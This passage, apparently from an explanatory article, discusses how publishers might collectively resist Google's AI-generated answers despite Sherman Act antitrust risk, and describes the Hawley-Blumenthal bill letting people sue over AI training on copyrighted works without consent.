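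Penske had predicted a "race to the bottom" even with an opt-out. Publishers could avoid this by bargaining jointly and refusing together, but competitors who agree to withhold their products from a buyer risk violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption, though Google could still build its answers from sites outside the group.

A later bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, dealt with AI directly. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works without consent. It was not aimed at the terms for appearing in search. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
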